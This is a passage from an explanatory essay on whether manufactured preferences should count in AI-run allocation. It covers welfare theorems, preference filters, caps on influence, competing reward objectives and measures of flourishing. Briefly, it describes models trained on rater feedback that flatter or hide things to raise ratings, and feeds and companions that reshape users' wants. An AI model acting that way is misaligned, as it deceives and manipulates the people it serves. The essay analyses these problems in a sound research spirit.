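| What B's maker does | Its profit | What people get | Satisfaction the allocator reports | Satisfaction by original tastes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | A | 600 | 600 |
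| Runs the campaign | $300 | B | 1,000 | 200 |
| Improves B | $200 | Improved B | 700 | 700 |

The campaign earns $100 more than the improvement, although the improvement would have left people better off by their original tastes. Creating a want is more profitable than satisfying an existing one whenever persuasion is the cheaper way to overtake the rival product and costs less than the sale brings in. AI could reduce the cost of both persuasion and product improvement, since it can help design better advertisements and better products, so it won't necessarily make persuasion the more profitable choice. But the allocator makes persuasion more attractive than it should be, because it rewards a high rating however the company got it.

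The maker might also criticize A instead of praising B. If a campaign cuts A's rating from 6 to 1, the allocator still switches to B, but this time reported satisfaction falls from 600 to 200. An inspector looking only for falling scores would catch this campaign but miss the one praising B.

Even without a seller trying to shape people's wants, the allocator's operator may have a reason to do so. Suppose B costs $1 to supply and A costs $4, and the operator is judged on costs and satisfaction. By persuading people to love B, the operator could save $300, less the cost of the campaign, and report happier customers. This is the influence incentive that Carroll and colleagues described, with a financial motive added.

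### When a market counts as efficient

Economists have a formal reason to think markets allocate goods well. The first fundamental theorem of welfare economics is that every competitive equilibrium is Pareto efficient, meaning that no feasible change would make someone better off without making someone else worse off. The theorem holds if there is a market for everything that matters to people, nobody is big enough to influence prices, and some small change in what a person has could always make them happier.

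To prove this, suppose a different allocation would be better for one shopper and no worse for anyone else. Her new basket must cost more than she can afford, or she would have bought it already. Nobody else's new basket can cost less than their present one, or they could have used the savings to buy something they liked better. The new allocation must therefore cost more in total than the present one. But in a competitive equilibrium, producers already supply the most valuable output they can at current prices, so the new allocation isn't feasible.

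The proof measures how well off people are by the preferences they have when they shop. If B's maker changes those preferences beforehand, the theorem still holds, but it guarantees only that no alternative is better by the new preferences. It doesn't show whether people would have been better off with A and their old tastes.

*Post-AGI Economies* (Perrier, 2026) restates the theorem for an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), in which AI systems may buy, sell and persuade. Perrier lists seven conditions under which an equilibrium is still efficient. Some concern whose welfare counts, which rights people have and whether buyers can check what they are getting, and others are close to the usual assumptions. The condition most relevant to manufactured wants is that nobody can unilaterally manipulate another person's autonomy, beliefs or preference formation, unless prices compensate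 for the effect or institutions govern it.

Another condition covers delegation. An AI agent that buys for someone must either pursue exactly what is good for her or bear a cost that brings its choices back into line. Perrier also shows how much an unfaithful agent can cost her. Let $W$ be the value of a purchase to her, $U$ the agent's own score for it, and $D = U - W$ the difference. If $z^{\#}$ is the best purchase for her and $z^{\dagger}$ is the one the agent makes, then

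$$W(z^{\#}) - W(z^{\dagger}) \le D(z^{\dagger}) - D(z^{\#}) \le 2\max|D|$$

For example, if the agent's scores are always within $5 of the true values, she can lose at most $10. In the worst case, the agent overrates the item it buys by $5 and underrates the best one by $5. This limit is reassuring about small errors, but it assumes $W$ is fixed, so it doesn't cover an agent that changes what she values.

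If one of the seven conditions fails, the market may still be efficient, but the theorem no longer guarantees it. When the failure is manipulation, Perrier suggests a corrective price, like a pollution tax. In the illustration, the campaign leaves each person 4 points worse off by the original ratings. If a point is worth $1, a tax of $4 per person persuaded would turn the maker's $300 profit into a $100 loss, and improving B would become the maker's best option.

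By the new ratings, however, the campaign makes each person 4 points better off, so by the same reasoning the government should pay the company $4 per person. Setting the tax therefore requires deciding which ratings count. Perrier decides this at the outset by assuming that satisfying an induced preference is worth less than satisfying one a person formed herself. His theorem shows where welfare economics depends on premise 3, but it isn't an independent argument for that premise.

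Under a second theorem, governments can treat fairness separately from efficiency. Given certain assumptions, a market can reach any Pareto-efficient allocation once the government has redistributed money in the right way. In a companion paper, Perrier (2026) lists seven conditions that the standard proof of this result needs in an economy with superintelligent AI. One is that after people receive the money and before they spend it, nobody manipulates their preferences in a way that changes what they would buy, unless the redistribution plan has allowed for it.

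Suppose a government works out that an extra $200 would lead poor households to buy the heating they need. It pays the money in October, and a games company then persuades some of these households to spend it on virtual armour. The markets work normally, but they no longer produce the allocation the government wanted. Perrier calls this a manipulation externality. He doesn't object to people changing their minds because of what they learn for themselves or from public information. A real government would face a further difficulty, because sellers would learn from its announcement who is about to have money and when.

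### Rivals, votes and exits

Markets, votes and AI planners differ in who can shape the wants they respond to.

| Allocator | Who can shape the wants | Who profits from doing so | Whether people can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market | Rival sellers, and the platforms that carry their messages | The seller and the platform | Usually, by buying elsewhere or not at all |
| Vote | Rival campaigns, and whoever words the question | Whoever gains from the result | Not from the result, but they can vote again |
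| AI planner | The planner, and anyone who can influence it | Its operator or its suppliers | Only if another allocator is available |

Persuaders can do more damage when one decision binds everybody. Suppose that, in the illustration with two goods, B's maker persuades only 51 of the hundred people, who now rate B at 7. In a market, those 51 buy B and the other 49 still buy A. If everyone votes on a single item for the whole group, B wins, and the 49 people who still rate it at 2 have to take it. By the original ratings, the market's total is 396 and the vote's is 200.

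An AI planner that adds up ratings would have stayed with A in this case, since B's total is only 455. But if the scale has no upper limit, a campaign that makes one person want B enough to rate it 500 would switch all hundred people to B. A planner could cap the ratings or give each person her own favourite, as a market does. Somebody has to choose such rules, and Wojtowicz and colleagues warn that settings like these concentrate power in whoever controls them.

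A defender of markets can accept that sellers manufacture wants and still prefer markets, because each seller has rivals trying to persuade the same people of something else. In the illustration, if A's maker responds with its own campaign and raises A's rating to 11, the allocator switches back to A, and people are as well off by their original ratings as they were at the start. Customers who feel cheated can also leave, which limits how far any seller can go. A planner with no competitors faces neither check, though it may have less reason to manufacture wants if it earns nothing from sales.

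This is a good argument against giving one body control over everything people receive, but a less persuasive defence of today's markets. The college students who would have paid to rid their campus of TikTok were free to delete the app, but quitting alone would have left them worse off than staying. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also warn that large companies can turn economic power into political power by lobbying and by controlling the information people see. A company that runs both the shop and the feed has fewer rivals than people might expect from the number of brands it sells.

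Rival persuaders don't always cancel each other out. Two shoe companies may offset each other's claims about whose shoes are better, but both campaigns encourage people to want new shoes. Few companies earn anything by encouraging people to be content with an old pair.

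## Repairing preferences as a measure, or replacing them

The allocator that switched from good A to good B treated every rating alike, including those that B's maker had paid to raise. Its designer could make it ignore some ratings, or could limit how far anyone may change a rating. A more drastic option is to stop counting wants and measure something else.

### Filtering what people want

Harsanyi was a preference utilitarian, but he did not count every want. In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (in Sen and Williams, *Utilitarianism and Beyond*, 1982), he distinguished a person's manifest preferences from her true ones, which are those she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and was in a fit state to choose. A diner who orders fish without knowing that it has gone off has a manifest preference for the fish and a true preference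 for something else. Harsanyi also excluded sadism, envy and malice, however well informed, because he thought utilitarianism rests on goodwill towards others, which gives nobody a reason to help one person hurt another.

The political theorist Robert Goodin defended such exclusions in *Laundering Preferences* (1986). Laundering removes hostile preferences before anyone counts them, whereas rights usually limit the result of a decision, as when a court stops a majority from expelling a minority. Goodin argued that laundering can respect people, since many of them would prefer that some of their own wants not be acted on.

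In 2009, the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel published a method meant to avoid guessing at hidden true preferences. It treats one option as better for a person than another if she never picks the second when the first is available. If her choice depends on something like the time of day or the order of a menu, which they call an ancillary condition, the method doesn't rank the two options. An economist can then discard choices if there is independent evidence that they were mistakes. Their example is an American visitor to London who looks left and steps in front of a car coming from the right, which isn't evidence that he wanted to be hit.

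This method gives a sensible answer about some manufactured wants. Suppose an advertisement raises what a woman is willing to pay for a pair of shoes from $60 to $80. If the advertisement is an ancillary condition, the shoes are worth between $60 and $80 to her. Finding this range requires both figures, and a shop seldom has both. Narrowing it requires evidence that one of the figures was a mistake.

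The most ambitious filter is *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed as a goal for a very powerful AI. If Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, a helpful friend hands him box B. Yudkowsky extended this to everybody. The AI would work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and act where those extrapolated wishes agreed.

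All these filters deal well with plain mistakes, but less well with a case like Tom's love of darts, because he isn't mistaken about anything. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) object that preferences alone can't settle what counts as full information or which conditions are ancillary, so someone has to bring in an outside judgement. The shoe company would call its advertisement information, while a critic would call it an ancillary condition. The researchers add that filters can only remove wants. A filter could discount Nadia's scrolling, but it couldn't add the demand for equal pay that Jayamma never made.

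There may also be no true preference for a filter to recover. Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden made this point in 2016 with the example of Joe, who picks cake when the cafeteria puts cake at the front and fruit when it puts fruit there. Even with perfect information and flawless reasoning, Joe may still want cake more when it is in front of him. He has made no error in either case, so removing his errors doesn't reveal which he really prefers.

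Idealising also has to start from an actual person, who may already have spent years with a feed. Full information would probably cure the converted Bob of his conspiracy theories, because they are false, but facts can't refute a taste for darts. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues draw a similar distinction. Informed preferences are a good target when a person's wants change because she learns something, but when they change through drift or an oppressive environment, the new wants needn't be any better informed than the old ones. They also think it far from clear how anyone would put extrapolated volition into practice.

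### Capping how far a system may move people

A designer who can't sort wants after the fact could instead limit how much a system changes them. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose a cap that they call bounded influence. They compare the preferences a person would have at time $t$ under the AI's policy $\pi$ with those she would have at the same time under some baseline policy $\pi_0$:

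$$\Delta_\theta(t) = d\left(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\right)$$

Here $\theta_t$ stands for her preferences and $d$ for a measure of distance. Because both sides refer to the same moment, changes that would have happened anyway, such as those that come with age, don't count as influence. The policy then has to satisfy two limits:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T}\Delta_\theta(t) \le B \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Delta_\theta(t) \le \delta_{\max}\ \text{ at every } t$$

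In an invented example, Tom's interest in darts runs from 0 to 10, the total budget $B$ is 6 and the limit $\delta_{\max}$ is 3.

| Tom's interest under | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Sum of gaps from baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The baseline | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| A pushy feed | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 9 |
| A gentler feed | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

The pushy feed exceeds both limits, while the gentler one stays within them for now. But if the gentler feed has made Tom permanently 2 points keener, the total reaches 7 in the fifth month and exceeds the budget. The budget therefore restricts a lasting hobby more than a passing craze, even though the hobby may do him more good.

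Comparing averages causes another problem. Suppose a feed is equally likely to push a centrist far left or just as far right. Her expected position stays in the centre, so the formula could register no influence.

Kanwal and Tran leave the baseline, the distance measure and the size of the caps for others to choose. They suggest that the baseline might be minimal intervention in some settings and a human tutor in education. They concede that a baseline of no intervention isn't enough where people's existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination. For example, an app meant to help a gambler lose interest in betting would quickly reach its cap by working as intended.

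They would combine the cap with other constraints. One forbids a system to increase the expected error in the factual beliefs behind a person's preferences. This would stop a system from converting Bob with false theories but would let Diana's trainer encourage her to exercise. Nobody could distinguish these cases using the ratings alone. Another constraint requires that the person not regret too much of what happened, judged by the preferences she ends up with. That one is easier to get around, since the converted Bob may look back with pleasure.

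### Eight objectives for a person who changes

Carroll and colleagues looked for an objective that would make such caps unnecessary. They compared eight, using small examples like Bob's.

| Objective | Whose ratings count | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Rewards converting Bob once the horizon is long enough |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Rewards converting Bob even in a single step |
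| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Can lock in the wants she started with |
| Natural shifts reward | Those she would have had without the system | Can't help her improve on that path, and may still push her off it |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, with no influence allowed | Often permits only doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person's at the current step only | Still rewards clickbait, and limits what the system can do |
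| Privileged reward | One set that somebody has declared correct | Somebody has to pick it, and the system may still push her away from it |
| ParetoUD | Those of every self she could become | Often permits only doing nothing |

Final reward is intuitively appealing, because people are often better judges of an experience in hindsight. But it favors converting Bob, because the converted Bob gives his own conversion 100, while the natural Bob would give being left alone only 10. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training language models on human feedback resembles this objective. Raters judge an answer after reading it, so the model can get a higher rating by flattering them or hiding something from them. Extrapolated volition falls under privileged reward.

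ParetoUD is one of the group's own proposals. A policy qualifies only if every self the person could become rates it at least as highly as doing nothing. From the policies that qualify, the designer picks one that no other policy could improve on for one self without being worse for another. If a girl rates piano lessons at 5 before she starts and at 20 once she can play, and both selves rate having no lessons at 0, the lessons qualify. Diana's trainer doesn't, because the tired Diana would rather be left alone, so she goes without the trainer under the same rule that protects Bob from the conspiracy feed.

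The rule is also odd because "every self she could become" includes selves that only the system could produce, so wants that nobody has manufactured yet can block a policy. For example, Bob may never have seen a conspiracy theory, but a possible Bob who was converted by one can still veto a policy that the real Bob would like.

These examples prove that each objective can fail, but they don't show how often it would fail with real users. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic that AI assistants might still help people in acceptable ways, because people manage to help their friends without a theory of which of a friend's selves should count. That is reasonable for an assistant that behaves like a friend, but less so for one whose company may earn money from the wants it encourages, as friends rarely do.

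Users could also set the limits themselves, so that no official has to decide how much influence is too much. A platform can let them choose a chronological feed, describe what they would like to see, or pick a feed that someone else has designed, as the social network Bluesky began to allow in 2023. But people choose settings based on the wants they already have, so Tom would ask for more darts. Controls are more useful to someone like Nadia, who already knows what she would like less of. The experiment on X suggests that timing matters as well, since people who switched the algorithm off kept following accounts it had led them to.

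### Opportunities and capabilities

In *The Community of Advantage* (2018), Sugden argues that we should ask whether people have the opportunity to get whatever they turn out to want, instead of whether their wants are satisfied. Someone who doesn't know what she will feel like doing on Saturday still has a reason to want plenty of options that day. Her preferences don't have to be consistent or well informed, because Sugden treats her as responsible for her own choices. Markets do well by this standard because they let people make any exchange that both sides agree to.

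On this view, premise 3 no longer matters. If value isn't measured by satisfying wants, it makes no difference whether a want deserves to count. Tom's streaming package would be an opportunity even if he hated darts, so the company can't improve its score by making him love darts.

A campaign that makes everyone want B can still change which opportunities exist, because shops will stop stocking A, and people who might have chosen A next year won't be able to. Someone also has to decide which opportunities matter, since a thousand nearly identical videos don't give a viewer a thousand times as much freedom as one. A further difficulty is that the college students who would have paid to get rid of TikTok could each delete the app, but none could choose a campus without it. Sugden also counts what groups could agree to do together, though organizing a whole campus is much harder than deleting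 an app.

The capability approach, which Sen began to develop in 1979 and Nussbaum later extended, sets a more demanding test by considering what people are actually able to do and be. A bicycle gives transport only to someone who can ride it. A person who fasts and a person who starves may eat equally little, but only the first could have chosen to eat. Nadia has the opportunity to put her phone down at midnight, since nobody would stop her, but it is less clear that she has the capability. This approach therefore gives her trouble more weight than Sugden's does.

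Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities, among them bodily health, practical reason and play. Sen declined to fix a list and left the choice to public discussion. A company could try to influence either the list or the discussion. A phone maker, for example, has a reason to persuade a ministry that constant connection is a basic capability, and much of the public discussion would take place on social media feeds. Persuading a whole country is harder than persuading one customer, but it is more profitable because the result applies to everyone.

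### What a good assistant would do

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow the norms of its role, which for a general assistant are those of a good assistant. Such an assistant doesn't assume it knows what a user wants, or pretend that one of two very different careers is clearly the better choice. It leaves the user room to change her values, doesn't manipulate those values, and refuses to help her harm others. They argue that current training already works partly in this way, because the people who compare a model's answers mostly judge whether the answers are helpful or harmless, rather than what they would personally enjoy.

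*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) argues that the norms themselves should come from agreement among the people they affect, because this keeps one party from simply imposing its view on the rest. In one of the paper's examples, most users would enjoy a model that can produce copyrighted short stories. Adding up their preferences would favour building it, but a fair agreement might give the copyright holders a veto. Working out what everyone would agree to takes a lot of time and computation, so the paper proposes approximations that take less of both for everyday decisions.

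A norm for recommender systems might allow a feed to introduce someone to darts but not to keep pushing darts just because they hold his attention. This would restrain the platform without anyone deciding whether Tom's want counts. But norms can be manufactured too. If companion apps protest whenever a user says goodbye, their users may come to believe sincerely that this is how a good friend behaves, and may say so when a panel asks. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that many existing social norms are oppressive. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, adds that negotiating norms depends on having the social infrastructure for it, so the process could worsen existing inequalities.

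Edelman and colleagues want systems to record more about what people value. An ordinary preference ranking shows that someone puts A above B, but not why. Their "thick model of value" also includes the reasons, and it restricts what can count as a value, so that an addiction or a passing fad doesn't qualify. They compare the model to a grammar, which limits how people can form sentences but not what they can talk about.

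Their main example is moral graph elicitation. Researchers used a language model to interview people about hard questions, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Some people first said it should tell her not to have one because of what the Bible says. When asked what they would consider in making such a choice, they mentioned things like whether she could talk to a mentor with more life experience. Participants then judged whether someone would become wiser by moving from one such value to another. The researchers combined these judgements into a graph and used it to identify the group's wisest values, instead of holding a vote. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value didn't win.

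The same group suggests using such models in markets. An intermediary would bargain for thousands of customers and pay a supplier according to how much it had improved their lives, as judged by their own values. The streaming company would then earn money for what darts adds to Tom's life, such as evenings with friends, instead of from his subscription.

Edelman and colleagues admit that thick models are still mostly theoretical. They also criticize methods that record values as plain text, partly because it is hard to distinguish a person's own values from those a chatbot suggested and the person accepted. Their own method relies on an interview with a language model, so it seems open to the same objection. The 89% figure doesn't resolve this, because people can find an interview fair without noticing how it influenced their answers. The group lists how to distinguish genuine moral help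 from subtle manipulation as one of its open research questions.

### Measuring how well people live

*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) proposes judging systems by whether they help people flourish. It defines a system's value as the lasting difference the system makes to what people and communities can do and be, compared with what would have happened without it. The measure covers physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary well-being, and it takes account of who gains and who loses. Some losses can't be justified by gains elsewhere, so a platform couldn't make up for manipulating its users by entertaining them more.

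Ruan compares two firms that use the same AI system to halve the hours of human work per unit of output. One dismisses workers quickly and monitors those who stay. The other shares the profits and shortens the working week. Both become more profitable, so they rank about equally on standard financial measures, but the second ranks higher under Ruan's theory.

Ruan also argues that when a system can shape preferences, engagement should never be the only measure of whether it benefits people. The experiment on AI companionship by Kirk and colleagues supports this, because people came to want more of it without any benefit to their health.

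A company could still influence reports of flourishing, for instance with a companion that keeps telling its users how much they have grown. Ruan expects people to game any measure that becomes a target and recommends several kinds of evidence, independent control of the indicators and outside audits. Sleep and blood pressure are harder to influence with words than a sense of fulfilment, but the choice of what to measure is easier to manipulate. Ruan's list includes a "collective expansion of consciousness", which many people wouldn't recognize as part of a good life, and Ruan accepts that governments, companies or experts could take control of how the indicators are weighted.

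### Paternalism and the skill of wanting

The standard objection to many of these proposals is that they are paternalistic, because they let someone else decide what is good for a person. Counting preferences appealed to people largely because it avoided this. Ruan replies that counting preferences isn't neutral either, because it favours people with money to spend and whoever controls the choices on offer. Ruan thinks it is better to make value judgements openly, where people can contest them, than to leave them to private companies. This is a good argument for openness, but it doesn't show that the open judgements would be any wiser.

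Thaler and Sunstein defended nudges by saying they should make people better off "as judged by themselves". Sugden doubts that this gives planners much guidance. If a customer judges cake better at one counter and fruit better at another, whoever arranges the counter also has to choose which judgement to respect.

The objection is strongest when a rule overrides a want someone already has. Taking away Tom's streaming package because a feed gave him the idea would be plainly paternalistic. A limit on how heavily the feed may promote darts would restrict the company instead, and Tom could still discover the game through a friend. But some users like having a feed find hobbies for them, and a strict cap would deny them that service.

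The computer scientist David Bau avoids much of this problem by treating wanting as a skill. In *The Art of Wanting* (2026), he argues that to want something well, a person has to understand what her choice would lead to, specify what she wants, and recognize afterwards whether she got it. A four-year-old who eats a whole bag of candy wanted the taste but not the stomachache. AI can trace consequences that nobody would work out alone, but Bau thinks this helps only if the person comes to understand them too. AI can therefore weaken or strengthen people's ability to want well, depending on how it is designed.

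Andy Jones, who works at Anthropic, objected that he doesn't recognize this rich inner process in himself and feels more like a plant growing towards the sun. Bau replied that people's wants have authority because people have to live with the consequences, whatever wanting feels like. He also thinks people can learn the skill, much as schoolchildren now learn statistics.

Bau's account doesn't give an allocator a way to rank outcomes, and it wouldn't disqualify Tom's want, since he knows what he gives up for darts and gets what he expects from it. The account might help him with his next hobby, if an assistant asked early on what he hoped to get out of it. Researchers could test whether an assistant makes people's wants better informed by asking people how much they expect to enjoy a purchase, then how much they enjoy it a month after buying it. If the assistant helps, the two answers should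 move closer together over time. This would also happen if the assistant had learned to talk people into being pleased with whatever they bought, so someone else should ask the second question.
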